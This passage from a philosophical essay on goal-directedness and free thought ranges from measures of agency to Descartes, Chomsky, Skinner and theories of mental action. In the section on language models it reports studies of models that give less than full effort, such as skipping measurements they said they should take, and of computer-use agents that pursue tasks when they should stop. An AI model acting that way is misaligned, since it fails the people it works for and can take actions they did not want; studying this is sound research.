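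MEG therefore measures evidence of goal-directedness, and a low score may only mean that the experimenter looked at the wrong variables. The score also depends on the situations in which the experimenter observed the system. For example, a mouse that runs towards anything yellow would get full marks for seeking cheese if the cheese were the only yellow object in the maze.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

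Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. In another, a mouse near a black hole will end up in it whichever way it goes, so a mouse that wants to fall in behaves no differently from one that doesn't. But these cases are weak objections to MEG, because a score of 0 is reasonable when behaviour can't provide any evidence.

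Their point about how finely we describe a goal is much harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. These are different goals, but the mouse's behaviour in the maze may fit all of them equally well. The same problem arises with the agent on the cliff, which seemed to want only the nearest squares although its reward covered others too. More experiments, such as offering the mouse a different cheese, would rule out some descriptions, but others would always remain. Rajcic and Søgaard add that other agents complicate things further. A mouse competing with another for the cheese might walk away from it as a bluff, and a simple measure would count this as evidence that it doesn't want cheese.

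Abel and colleagues make a more general claim. They take the definition of agency from Barandiaran and colleagues, split its normativity condition into having a goal and adapting in pursuit of it, and argue that each of the resulting four conditions holds only relative to a choice the observer makes. They call the four choices together a *reference frame*:

- *Where the boundary lies.* The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
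- *Which variables the causal model contains.* Kenton and colleagues admit that their own test may find an agent under one choice of variables and none under another.
- *What counts as a meaningful goal.* A broken thermostat that always gives the same output could have the goal of giving that output, unless we adopt some principle that excludes such goals.
- *What counts as adapting.* A program that follows a fixed rule changes its output when its input changes, but it never changes the rule.

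Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is *frame-dependent*. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to future work. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

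That objection seems hasty. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once we choose a frame, the train has a definite speed. Likewise, once we choose to ask about the mouse and the cheese, nobody's opinion affects whether the mouse would change direction on worse ice. But Abel and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they call the choice of frame arbitrary. They show that several frames are often plausible, which doesn't make all frames equally good. For example, a cell builds its own membrane, so the membrane is a better place to draw the boundary than a line around the cell and half the dish.

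### Tests on language models

A low score on a task can mean that a system isn't trying or that it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within the model's abilities − random result).

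A score of 1 means that the model fully uses its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. Random choices produce 15 cm on average, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and it builds 17 cm. Its score is 2/3. A less capable model that fully uses its abilities would score 1, even if its tower were shorter.

The tests used a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of around 10%, so a careful builder would measure every block several times. To measure the model's ability, Everitt and colleagues separately had it estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated thousands of towers built by someone who made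 errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build these towers despite random slips and interruptions from irrelevant Wikipedia passages, and do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't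 matter made them worse.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently each rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the method measures something fairly stable. But it assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model also makes less than full effort when it has only one block to measure, the test will underestimate its abilities and its goal-directedness score will be too high. The tests also cover only the goal in the prompt. If a company trained its model to finish quickly and keep its answers short, taking only one measurement could be an efficient way to pursue that goal instead. The models are from early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to newer systems.

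In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal workings of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. They had it move to a goal square through grids with varying numbers of walls. It did worse on grids that were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

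They also trained a second, much smaller network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The map was blurry, with the goal and the model's own position roughly in the right places. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map. The model may therefore have been heading for the goal with a poor idea of where things were, which its behaviour alone would not have revealed. This evidence is suggestive at best, because with only four possible moves an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by luck, and because simple attempts to alter the model's activity at single layers did not change what it did.

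Too much goal-directedness can also be a fault. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tests whether language models that operate a computer show "blind goal-directedness", which means pursuing a task when the circumstances should have made them stop or reconsider. A second language model reads the record of each run and judges separately whether the tested model showed an intention to do this and whether it carried it out.

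### Why a low score is not a sign of free thought

If goal-directedness and free thought were opposites, these measures would give us a test for free thought at no extra cost, since a low score for one would be a high score for the other. But the program that strings random dictionary words together would score close to 0 for any goal we might suggest, because no goal helps us to predict the next word. The daydreamer on the train may score close to 0 as well, for the same reason. Her thoughts make sense and the program's output doesn't, and nothing in the score reflects the difference. (Some computer searches also work without an objective, and their results are far from gibberish.)

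A high score doesn't distinguish routine from varied behaviour either. Suppose a mouse can choose from eight corridors, four of which lead to cheese. One mouse always takes the same good corridor, and another takes a different good corridor every day. Desire for cheese predicts both equally well, since it narrows eight options to four, so both have a MEG of ln 8 − ln 4, or about 0.69. Kagan and colleagues describe a similar contrast between artificial agents that maximise a reward and agents that try to keep as many paths open as possible. The second kind can perform just as well while behaving far more diversely.

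A test for free thought therefore has to look at the thoughts themselves.

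## What is meant by free, unbounded thought?

Nobody can observe another person's thoughts directly, so the fullest account of free thought starts from speech. It goes back to the French philosopher René Descartes, who wondered how to tell a human being from a machine that looked like one.

### Descartes' language test

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes proposed two tests for telling a machine that imitates a human from a real person. One was conversation. He could easily imagine a machine that uttered words, even in response to something acting on its organs. But he thought no machine could arrange words in enough different ways to reply fittingly to whatever people said in its presence, as even the least intelligent people can.

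Descartes accepted the mechanical philosophy, which explained natural events by physical parts and the contact between them. He thought it could explain everything that animals do but not human conversation, so he concluded that human beings also have an immaterial mind. The linguist Noam Chomsky (2011), in *Creative aspect of language use*, notes that Descartes wrote very little about language, but that what he wrote plays a significant part in his general view.

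Géraud de Cordemoy, a follower of Descartes, extended the test in 1668. *Creative Minds Like Ours?* (Carchidi, 2024) draws several conditions from Cordemoy's text. The other being's signs must have no necessary connection with its state, and they must fit and build on its partner's signs. They must also give the partner a new idea that relates to something already in the partner's mind. Suppose a traveller remarks that it looks like rain, and a stranger replies that his sister is getting married outdoors on Saturday. The traveller knew nothing about the wedding, but he sees at once how it relates to the rain.

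In the early nineteenth century, the German scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt went much further than Descartes, who had treated conversation as evidence of a mind. Humboldt called language an "independent and original cause", which made language itself a source of new events. He described human mental power as something that breaks suddenly into a course of events otherwise governed by cause and effect.

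Descartes' test resembles the Imitation Game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine succeeds if a human judge takes it for a person in conversation. But Turing offered his game as a *replacement* for the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss. Descartes thought there was a fact to discover, and he used conversation to discover it, much as a chemist uses litmus paper to find out whether a liquid is acidic. (The comparison with litmus is Chomsky's.)

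### Stimulus-free, unbounded and appropriate

In the 1960s Chomsky revived these observations as "the creative aspect of language use". Speech is creative in this sense if it is stimulus-free, unbounded and appropriate, whether or not it is artistic. Telling a friend about the weekend can be creative in this way.

Speech is *stimulus-free* if nothing in the speaker's surroundings fixes what she says. Asoulin (2013), in *The Creative Aspect of Language Use and the Implications for Linguistic Science*, gives the example of someone who talks about elephants when none are present, or about a book of Lorca's poems while looking at elephants on an African plain. A stimulus may still prompt such speech, as the question about the weekend prompted the reply about the cello.

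*Unbounded* speech is unlimited in range. Carchidi accepts that most people rely heavily on stock phrases, but the claim is about what speakers can do. Someone who answers "fine, thanks" nine times out of ten can still produce a sentence nobody has heard before.

Speech is *appropriate* if other people judge that it suits the situation. On Chomsky's account, listeners recognise a remark as fitting when they might have reacted similarly themselves, and when it gives them thoughts that correspond to the speaker's. *Appropriate* can't mean "caused by the situation", because then no speech could be both appropriate and stimulus-free. It can't mean "serves a particular purpose" either, since people use language for any number of purposes.

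That leaves the idea rather vague. Asoulin doubts that anyone could list the circumstances in which a given sentence would be appropriate, and he points out that defining an appropriate circumstance as one that speakers and hearers judge to be coherent only restates the question. Also, when a remark doesn't seem to fit, listeners look for an interpretation on which it does. A charitable enough listener could probably find some sense in a random sentence, so a long conversation is better evidence of appropriateness than a single remark, which is poor evidence.

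Speech must have all three properties at the same time, because each pair of them is easy to achieve without the third:

- A talking calculator can read out the answer to any sum, however long, if it has enough memory. Its range is unlimited and its answers fit, but the keys someone presses settle what it says. It isn't stimulus-free.
- A man knows twenty proverbs and never says anything else. He chooses them well, and nothing in the room dictates which one he will choose or whether he will speak at all. His speech is stimulus-free and appropriate, but it isn't unbounded.
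- The program that strings random dictionary words together does little better if it follows the rules of English grammar. It is as likely to answer a question about the weekend with "Eleven bishops have melted the ladder" as with anything else. Its sentences are stimulus-free and unbounded, but they aren't appropriate, except by luck.

These are properties of speech, and they need some adjustment to apply to silent thought. Nobody hears the daydreamer on the train, so nobody can judge whether her thoughts are appropriate. The nearest equivalent is that they make sense to her and would make sense to someone else if she described them. It also seems reasonable that anyone who can say an unlimited number of different things, and mean them, can think them too. Speech with these properties is therefore good evidence of free thought, but its absence isn't good evidence against it, because a person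 who can't speak may think as freely as anyone.

### How the theory of computation split the problem

Descartes did not know how a finite physical thing could produce an unlimited variety of sentences. In the 1930s, mathematicians including Turing, Alonzo Church and Emil Post worked out a general theory of computation, which showed how finite rules can produce infinitely many results. The basic method is recursion, where a rule applies to its own output.

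Asoulin illustrates it with the phrase "the hole in the tree in the glade by the stream". Two rules are enough to produce phrases of this kind:

1. "The hole", "the tree", "the glade" and "the stream" are place phrases.
2. Any place phrase followed by "in" or "by" and one of those four nouns is also a place phrase.

There are 4 phrases with a single noun. Each further noun multiplies the number by 8, because there are two prepositions and four nouns to choose from. The number of phrases with *n* nouns is therefore

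4 × 8ⁿ⁻¹,

which comes to 32 for two nouns and 536,870,912 for ten. Many of them are silly ("the stream in the hole by the hole"), but there is no longest one.

Linguists use the term *productivity* for this ability to build new structures without limit from a finite set of elements and rules. Chomsky and others proposed that the human brain contains such a system, far more complicated than the two rules above, which they could study scientifically. A finite mechanism turned out to be enough for one of the abilities that had seemed to require an immaterial mind.

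But the rules don't determine which phrase anyone will utter, or when. A woman out walking might say "the hole in the tree" to point out an owl's nest or to continue an argument about woodpeckers, or she might see the hole and say nothing. *Creativity* in the Cartesian sense is the free and fitting use of a productive capacity. The theory of computation did not explain it, and Chomsky still called it a mystery in 2017. Generative linguists, who follow his approach, therefore separate *competence*, the internal system that makes speech possible, from *performance*, what people do with it. Carchidi calls this a deliberate lowering of expectations. Asoulin likewise argues that a science of language can study the mechanisms behind speech but may be unable to explain how they enter into free action.

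Carchidi returned to the distinction in a later paper, *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled*, which argues that people constantly confuse the two and that language models have only productivity. The distinction is useful whether or not he is right about the models. Longer and more varied output is evidence only of greater productivity, since the random program's output can also be as long and varied as we like.

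### Chomsky's argument against Skinner

The claim that speech is stimulus-free opposed the view of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who tried in *Verbal Behavior* (1957) to explain speech with concepts from his experiments on animals. In a typical experiment, a rat gets food by pressing a bar, but only while a light is flashing, and it soon learns to press only then. The light is then a stimulus that controls the rat's behaviour, and the experimenter can use it to predict and even produce the pressing. Skinner hoped to predict and control speech in a similar way.

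Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, argued that the word "stimulus" loses its meaning when Skinner applies it to speech. If someone looking at a red chair says "red", Skinner's explanation is that the chair's redness controlled her response. If she says "chair", the explanation is that its "chairness" did. Skinner also supposed that a viewer who says "Dutch" in front of a painting is responding to very subtle properties of the picture. But the viewer might have said that it was hanging too low or clashed with the wallpaper, or asked whether her companion remembered last summer's camping trip. For each of these remarks, Skinner would have to name another property of the painting as the stimulus.

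There will always be such a property, because objects have as many properties as we have ways of describing them. So Skinner's method can account for any remark, but only after the viewer has made it. As Chomsky put it, "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response." The rat's light is different, since the experimenter can see it flash before the rat does anything. McGinn, in *Freedom and Bondage in Psychology*, traces the idea of a stimulus to nineteenth-century psychophysics, which studied how physical causes lead to psychological effects. An experimenter in that field can measure the brightness of a lamp before asking anyone what they see, but nobody can measure chairness.

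A goal or stimulus that fits every possible behaviour doesn't explain any of it. A made-up utility function that rewards a system for doing exactly what it did has this fault.

Chomsky also pointed out that he had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow", though neither the man nor the city had stimulated him. Skinner held elsewhere that a stimulus controls a response if its presence makes the response more probable, but people are not more likely to say a friend's full name when the friend is in front of them. Chomsky also saw a dilemma for psychologists. If they call every physical event that an organism can react to a stimulus, they haven't shown that behaviour follows laws. If they reserve the word for events lawfully connected with behaviour, then behaviour is lawful by definition, but most of what people do no longer counts as behaviour.

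This is a convincing case against explaining speech by outside stimuli. It doesn't show that speech has no causes, and Chomsky didn't claim in 1959 that it did. He wrote that anyone predicting the behaviour of a complex organism or machine would naturally expect to need to know its internal structure as well as the stimuli. He thought the factors Skinner had left out could be studied scientifically. An essay in The New York Review of Books makes a similar point about the tone of Chomsky's attack, which relied on rigorous analysis rather than the protest of a humanist who resented being treated as a machine.

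### From "no identifiable stimulus" to "no cause"

Chomsky's later statements are bolder. In 1996, in a passage Asoulin quotes, he described ordinary speech as "appropriate to circumstances but uncaused". In a 2017 essay in Inference, he took up the Cartesian contrast between being *impelled* and being *inclined*. A machine may be impelled to act in a certain way but can't be inclined to, while human beings are often inclined to act without being impelled. The friend with the cello was inclined to mention it, because it was on her mind and someone had asked about her weekend, but nothing forced her to.

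The philosophers Richard McDonough and James McGilvray have defended the idea that such speech has no ordinary cause, and Carchidi draws on both of them. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A causal explanation in science connects an outcome with a starting point that we can identify independently of the outcome.
2. Nobody can identify such a starting point for ordinary speech in the speaker's surroundings.
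3. Nobody can identify one in the speaker's internal states either, since no list pairs bodily states with sentences.
4. So ordinary speech is not caused, at least in any sense of "cause" that science recognises.

McDonough supports this by comparing people with machines. An engineer can in principle explain the output of any machine, however clever, by describing what goes on inside it. A guided missile, for example, changes course because data from the target affect its workings. People's intelligent behaviour doesn't seem to vary with the physical quantities around them in this way. McGilvray discusses the explanations people offer after the event. If a man mentions his brother and we notice a photograph on the wall, we may decide that the photograph made him do it. McGilvray thinks this only interprets what happened as part of a pattern, because we would have been just as ready to explain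 his silence.

The conclusion is too strong for these premises. Every digit from a seeded random-number generator has a cause inside the machine, but someone who searched only the room around it would find nothing that predicts the next digit. Failing to find a cause is evidence that there isn't one only if the search would probably have found it, and nobody has come close to searching a human brain in enough detail for that.

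The missing list of bodily states doesn't help either, because a single event can have a cause without belonging to a type of event that always has the same cause. When a thrown ball breaks a window, the ball causes the cracks, even though no list matches kinds of throw to the exact patterns of cracks they make.

Georges Rey, a philosopher who generally defends Chomskyan linguistics, rejects the conclusion. He thinks speech is as "compelled" as the motions of any machine. According to Filosofisk supplement's *An Interview With Georges Rey*, he also thinks Chomsky won't accept that his own theories depend on mental states that are *about* things such as syllables, words and sentences. If Rey is right, those theories already contain good candidates for the internal causes of speech.

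Carchidi objects that people who treat all behaviour as caused assume what they need to prove. This is fair against a bare assertion that speech is compelled. But there is plenty of evidence that speech has *some* causes in the brain, since alcohol, tiredness and strokes all change how people talk. That evidence is far from enough to show that such causes determine every word, as "compelled" suggests.

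Another reply is that speech may be caused, but by so many things inside and outside the speaker that nobody could ever sort them out. The path of a leaf in the wind is unpredictable too, and it still has causes. Carchidi answers, following McDonough, that this complexity doesn't explain why speech, unlike the leaf's path, fits the situation. A speaker could utter any of infinitely many sentences, and she regularly picks one of the few that others find appropriate.

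Carchidi is right that complexity alone doesn't explain this, but a process can produce fitting results and still have causes. Suppose a chess program finds five moves that are about equally good and uses a seeded generator to pick one. Nothing on the board determines which of the five it plays, though all five suit the position. Anyone with the program and the seed could explain the choice completely. The program lacks the unlimited range of language, but finite rules already explain that range.

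Carchidi would call the program's moves appropriate only in a "functional" sense, because people decided what counts as a good move and judge whether the program has found one. He contrasts this with human speech, which has no fixed relation to anyone's purposes. This may well be an important difference between people and chess programs, and it is closely related to the question of whether a system's goals are its own. But it is a difference in who sets the standard, and it doesn't show that human speech is uncaused.

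### Can meanings be causes?

If causes in the surroundings explain too little, one option is to count more things as causes, as Potter and Mitchell (2025) propose for neuroscience in *Beyond Mechanism*. They argue that the firing of particular neurons is only part of the cause of a behaviour, even though experimenters can now make a mouse feed or avoid something by using light to switch those neurons on.

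They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A *triggering cause* sets a process off, as turning the key starts a car. A *structuring cause* makes the process work the way it does, as the person who wired the car made the key start the engine and not the radio. In the conversation about the weekend, the question was the trigger. The structuring causes include years of learning English, the friendship, and whatever first made the cello appealing. This gives a simple explanation of Skinner's failure. People answer the same question differently because their histories have prepared them differently, and studying the question won't reveal those histories.

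Potter and Mitchell also include *meanings* among the causes. A lamprey, an eel-like fish, swims away from a large looming shadow and towards a small moving object. The shadow means danger to the lamprey only in the sense that it leads directly to a suitable response. More complex animals have internal states that indicate what is there without dictating what to do about it, and the rest of the nervous system can use this information in many ways. What the animal then does depends on what these states mean to it, given everything it has learned, and on its current needs and goals. (A goal in this sense is a state the animal is in now, so the future doesn't have to reach back and cause anything.)

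Their proposal offers at least the start of a biological account of stimulus-freedom. Once an internal state can carry information about something without triggering a fixed response, an animal's behaviour need not be determined by any present stimulus. For example, a person can remember an elephant and compare it with a cello without mentioning either.

Carchidi argues in *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* that this account describes the use of language without explaining it. Saying that someone's words came from what she meant assumes a person who already uses language to mean things, which is what needed explaining. He also thinks the account stretches the word "cause" to cover whatever lies behind intelligent behaviour. Potter and Mitchell's "cause" may then be only a *reason*, something that makes the behaviour understandable without explaining it scientifically.

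We can often find out what someone believes before she speaks, so her words aren't the only evidence of what she means. If they were, the objection would be decisive, because "She said that she was learning the cello because she was in a state that meant she was learning the cello" explains no more than chairness does. But her husband, who saw her order the cello, could have guessed what she would talk about, and if the shop had rung to cancel the order, she would probably have given a different answer. Her belief therefore makes a difference to what she says, which is Potter and Mitchell's test of causation. The belief can also be a reason. Davidson held that reasons are causes, and Carchidi needs an argument that a belief can't be both.

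Still, the husband couldn't have predicted her exact words, or been certain that she would mention the cello at all. Potter and Mitchell believe that noise in the nervous system leaves the outcome partly open, and they don't claim that meanings fix it. On their view, speech has causes that make some remarks more likely than others without making any of them inevitable, which is a reasonable interpretation of "inclined but not impelled".

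### No known explanation, or no cause?

People in this debate conflate two claims. The weaker claim is that nobody has a scientific explanation of why people say what they do on ordinary occasions, and perhaps nobody ever will. The stronger claim is that what they say has no cause.

Asoulin makes only the modest claim. He writes that the issue is whether a science of language can do anything useful with causes, not whether they exist. Carchidi moves between the modest claim and the strong one. He treats the lack of an identifiable stimulus as a reason to think that speech is not determined, but he ends the later paper by allowing that scientific explanations of ordinary speech are possible, though they may not fit our current understanding of causality. Chomsky's "uncaused" sounds like the strong claim, but in 1994 he wrote more carefully that there is little reason to believe that normal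 behaviour is caused "in any known sense of the term".

The evidence supports the modest claim. Skinner's programme failed for the reasons Chomsky gave, and the later accounts are better at explaining why speech can be flexible than why someone makes a particular remark. But our difficulty explaining particular remarks may have more to do with us than with speech. Carchidi's 2024 paper cites the view that human minds may be unable to solve some problems because of how they happen to be built, which would not make the problems profound in themselves. A remark could have an ordinary cause that no human will ever understand.

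Evidence for the strong claim is harder to find. Chomsky's essay in Inference quotes a passage from Descartes on the will, which relies on the fact that when we affirm or deny something, "we do not feel we are determined by any external force". Most people feel this way most of the time, but the feeling is weak evidence, since we don't feel our neurons firing either.

Free thought, as the three marks define it, doesn't depend on the strong claim. Speech can be stimulus-free, unbounded and appropriate even if events inside the speaker cause every word. Determinism raises a separate question, which is whether such speech would still count as free if the distant past had fixed those events.

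### Do speakers have a goal?

Even if appropriate speech doesn't serve a set purpose, free speech usually has a goal, because people usually talk to get something across. Suppose the friend mishears "cello" as "jello" and looks puzzled. The speaker's behaviour is goal-directed when she says it again more slowly and, if that fails, mimes drawing a bow across the strings.

McGilvray's point is compatible with this. He denies that language use has the *fixed* relation to a goal that the calculator's answers have, and a speaker can pursue any goal she likes or change it halfway through a sentence. Carchidi agrees that speech is still purposive even though people can use it for any purpose. A goal also rules out most sentences but leaves an unlimited number to choose from. Someone who wants to tell a friend about her cello can begin with the price, the neighbours, or a concert she went to when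 she was nine.

Ordinary conversation therefore shows that the same behaviour can be both goal-directed and free. It also raises the possibility that free speech *requires* agency, because a remark may be appropriate only if it is meant as a response. Suppose someone asked the program that makes random sentences about the weekend, and it happened to print "I've decided to learn the cello". The words would fit, but once she found out how the program worked, she would stop treating them as an answer, because nothing in the program meant to answer her.

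If a remark is appropriate only when the speaker means something by it, a free speaker must have intentions and must therefore be an agent in Davidson's sense. *Cognitive Modules, Creativity and Choice*, a thesis critical of Chomsky, makes a similar connection, arguing that creativity is an aspect of autonomy and not part of our innate cognitive structures. Chomsky's own definition is weaker, because it depends on whether other people recognise the remark as fitting, and the random program could produce one fitting sentence by luck.

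Silent thought doesn't raise the same difficulty. The woman on the train isn't trying to tell anyone about her grandmother's kitchen, and her thoughts can make sense without being an answer to anything. Even if only an agent can speak freely, something that isn't an agent might be able to think freely, unless having a thought is a kind of action.

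## Is thinking something a thinker does?

People usually talk about thinking as something they do. They tell each other to think harder and blame each other for not thinking. If having a thought is an action, freedom of thought is a special case of agency, and only agents can think freely. But a free thinker needn't be an agent if thoughts just happen to people, as headaches do.

### Thoughts that arrive by themselves

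The philosopher Galen Strawson (2003), in *Mental ballistics*, argued that very little of thinking is action. He counts it as action when people set their minds to a problem, concentrate on it and stop their attention from drifting. After that, in his view, they can only wait for a thought to come. He calls the process ballistic because, like a thrown object, it carries on without further help from the will.

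*Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli, 2017) collects Strawson's comparisons. A woman who jumps off a wall acts when she jumps, but her fall isn't a second action. A man who throws a dart doesn't perform another action when it enters the board, and someone who plants a tree doesn't do the growing.

Part of Strawson's case is about control. I can intend to raise my arm before it goes up, but I can't intend to have a particular new thought before I have it, because the intention would already contain the thought. The rest is about how thinking feels. He reports that even when he reasons deliberately, he seems to be waiting for something to turn up.

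Seli thinks the argument from control sets too strict a standard for action. Someone who divides 1,216 by 8 doesn't know beforehand that she will think "152", or she wouldn't need to divide. But she knows what kind of thought she is after, and her decision to do the sum helps to produce it. And if nothing counts as an action once a process has taken over from the will, raising an arm doesn't count either, because nerves and muscles carry out most of the movement. Seli prefers to call thinking the answer a *non-basic* action, one that a person performs by doing something else.

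This is a good reply for long division, where a reliable method leads to the answer. It is weaker for a poet who needs a last line, because she may do everything right and the line may still never come.

Seli also doubts that Strawson's feeling of passivity is independent evidence, because believing that thoughts just happen may make them feel that way. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, a participant and someone secretly working for the experimenters jointly moved a cursor around a screen of about 50 objects. The experimenters' helper forced some of the stops. The participant heard the name of the object through headphones before or after the cursor reached it, and rated how far they had intended each stop. The closer the name came before a forced stop, the more strongly participants rated the stop as intended. People also tend to perceive an action and its effect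 as closer together in time than they are, a bias that psychologists associate with feeling in control. In a 2014 experiment, this bias was weaker in people who had read essays against free will.

Both experiments used bodily movements, so they are only indirect evidence about thinking. The cursor experiment also weakens any argument that relies on the opposite feeling, since people felt they had intended something that another person did. Seli accepts this and concludes that how thinking feels is a poor guide to whether it is action.

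### Seven animals whose names begin with "g"

Alfred Mele, a philosopher of action, discusses the task of thinking of seven animals whose names begin with "g". For a man doing this silently, "goat" and "giraffe" might come at once before he gets stuck. He pictures himself walking round a zoo, and "gorilla" and "gibbon" come to him, along with "jaguar", which he rejects. He then pictures a farmyard, which brings "goose" and then "goat" again, which he doesn't count twice. Finally he tries the sounds "ga" and "ge" and gets "gazelle" and "gecko".

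He didn't choose any of the seven names. To choose "gecko", he would have needed to have it in mind already. Strawson is right about that, but the man did several things between names. He thought about the zoo, gave up on it, tried the farm and kept count.

Mele's reply to Strawson depends on distinguishing between trying to do something and trying to bring it about that one does it. Perhaps nobody can, strictly speaking, try to think of seven such animals. But the man can try to bring it about that he thinks of them, and when he succeeds, he has performed an action, even though he never moved. In another of Mele's examples, which Seli mentions, Mele tries to remember what he ate on a certain evening by asking himself what else he did that day, hoping the meal will come back to him.

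Strawson could accept nearly all of this, since he allows for preparing, steering and starting again. The remaining dispute is whether the whole search is an action when its most important moments are not. We readily accept this in other cases, such as fishing, which is something an angler does even though the fish has to bite. The man's search also fits the definition of goal-directed behaviour, because he changed his method when the zoo no longer helped.

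Some thoughts involve no waiting. When someone counts silently to ten, each number comes when she means it to. Brian O'Shaughnessy makes a similar point in *Mental Actions*, a collection of essays edited by Lucy O'Brien and Matthew Soteriou. He argues that when someone tries to remember a name and succeeds, her trying causes the remembering, but when she talks to herself silently, the willing and the acting are the same thing.

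People perform some thoughts on purpose, such as counting to ten in their heads, much as they raise their arms, but these thoughts tend to be the least inventive. The newer a thought is to the thinker, the less she can have aimed at it in advance. If freedom of thought meant performing each thought on purpose, counting would therefore be a better example of it than having an idea.

### Settling a question for reasons

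The man wasn't waiting for anything when he rejected "jaguar", but he had little choice. He could have cheated and counted it, but he couldn't have made himself *believe* that it begins with "g".

Hieronymi (2010), in *Research Overview*, places belief between actions, such as raising a hand, and things that merely happen to us, such as headaches. Believing isn't like raising a hand, because nobody can believe the butler is guilty just to win a bet. It also differs from having a headache, because we expect someone who thinks the butler is guilty to defend that belief with reasons, whereas if we ask why she has a headache, we want to know what caused it.

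Hieronymi's *Controlling Attitudes* (2004) distinguishes two ways in which people control what they believe. *Managerial* control is the kind we have over ordinary objects such as coffee cups. Suppose a man can't sleep because he is worried that his friends didn't get home through a storm. Believing that they are safe would help him, so he rings them, and if they answer, he has brought about the belief he wanted. People exercise *evaluative* control just by answering a question. Suppose a woman thinks the drive to the airport will take 45 minutes, then learns that she has to leave at rush hour and concludes that it will take longer. She changed her belief in changing her answer, without doing anything *to* the belief.

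The distinction explains why nobody can believe something just because it would be useful. Hieronymi's argument goes roughly like this:

1. A reason is a consideration that bears on a question.
2. Which attitude a person forms by answering a question depends on what the question is. Answering "Are my friends safe?" produces a belief about the friends.
3. "I would sleep better if I believed it" bears on a different question, whether the belief would be good to have.
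4. Answering *that* question produces a belief about a belief, or an intention to acquire one. To get any further, the man has to act on himself.

Bernard Williams had argued earlier that nobody could regard something as a belief while knowing that she had acquired it at will, without regard to its truth. Jonathan Bennett objected by imagining a community, Credam, whose members occasionally will themselves into a belief and then forget having done so. Hieronymi replies that the people of Credam only manage their beliefs very efficiently. A pill that produced a belief and erased the memory of taking it would have the same effect, and making the process faster doesn't turn it into believing at will.

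Hieronymi argues that intentions work the same way. A government might think it useful to *intend* to retaliate if attacked, because the intention would deter an enemy, without thinking retaliation would be right. But it can't form the intention for that reason alone. It would have to do something more, such as rigging its own bombs to explode at home unless launched.

This view draws on an idea from the Kantian tradition, that judging is free when it answers to reasons, not when the thinker can judge as she likes. When the mathematician in the bath sees that her proof works, she can't help believing the theorem. On the Kantian view her thinking is still as free as thinking can be, because the proof settles what she believes, and not her mood or her hopes for promotion. If freedom of thought were instead a matter of choosing what to believe, she would have lost it on seeing the proof. Being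 able to disbelieve the theorem because she had bet against it would give her an extra option without making her a freer thinker.

"Answering to reasons" must mean more than arriving at the right answer, or a pocket calculator would judge freely whenever it displayed a correct result. John Gibbons suggests in *Mental Actions* that to be active, a person must be moved not just by a reason but by the fact that she *sees* it as a reason. That seems to be the right sort of addition, though it leaves open what seeing something as a reason involves.

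Thomas Pink, in the same volume, objects to basing moral responsibility on this capacity. Beliefs, desires and emotions can all respond to reasons, and Pink thinks we are plainly not responsible for them in the way we are for our actions. He thinks a decision is different because it is itself an action with a goal. But Hieronymi (2008), in *Responsibility for Believing*, argues that people can be spiteful or disrespectful *in* what they believe, and this seems right. Someone who believes the worst of a friend on weak evidence has wronged that friend a little, even without choosing to believe it.

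Strawson and Hieronymi both hold that once a person finds the reasons convincing, the belief needs no further act. Strawson concludes that reaching the belief isn't something she does, while Hieronymi thinks this is what activity is like in this part of the mind. Hieronymi's view is stronger, because if a thought were active only when the thinker had first chosen it, that choice would need an earlier choice, and so on without end. In *Reflection and Responsibility*, Hieronymi (2013) traces a related mistake to the assumption that control over ourselves must resemble control over ordinary objects.

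Still, this account covers only states of mind in which a person answers a question, and the woman on the train who thinks of her grandmother's kitchen isn't answering one.

### How much thinking is unguided?

Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert (2010) used a phone app to ask 2,250 adults, at random moments of the day, what they were doing and whether they were thinking about something else. They were thinking about something else in 46.9% of the samples overall, and in at least 30% of the samples for every activity except making love.

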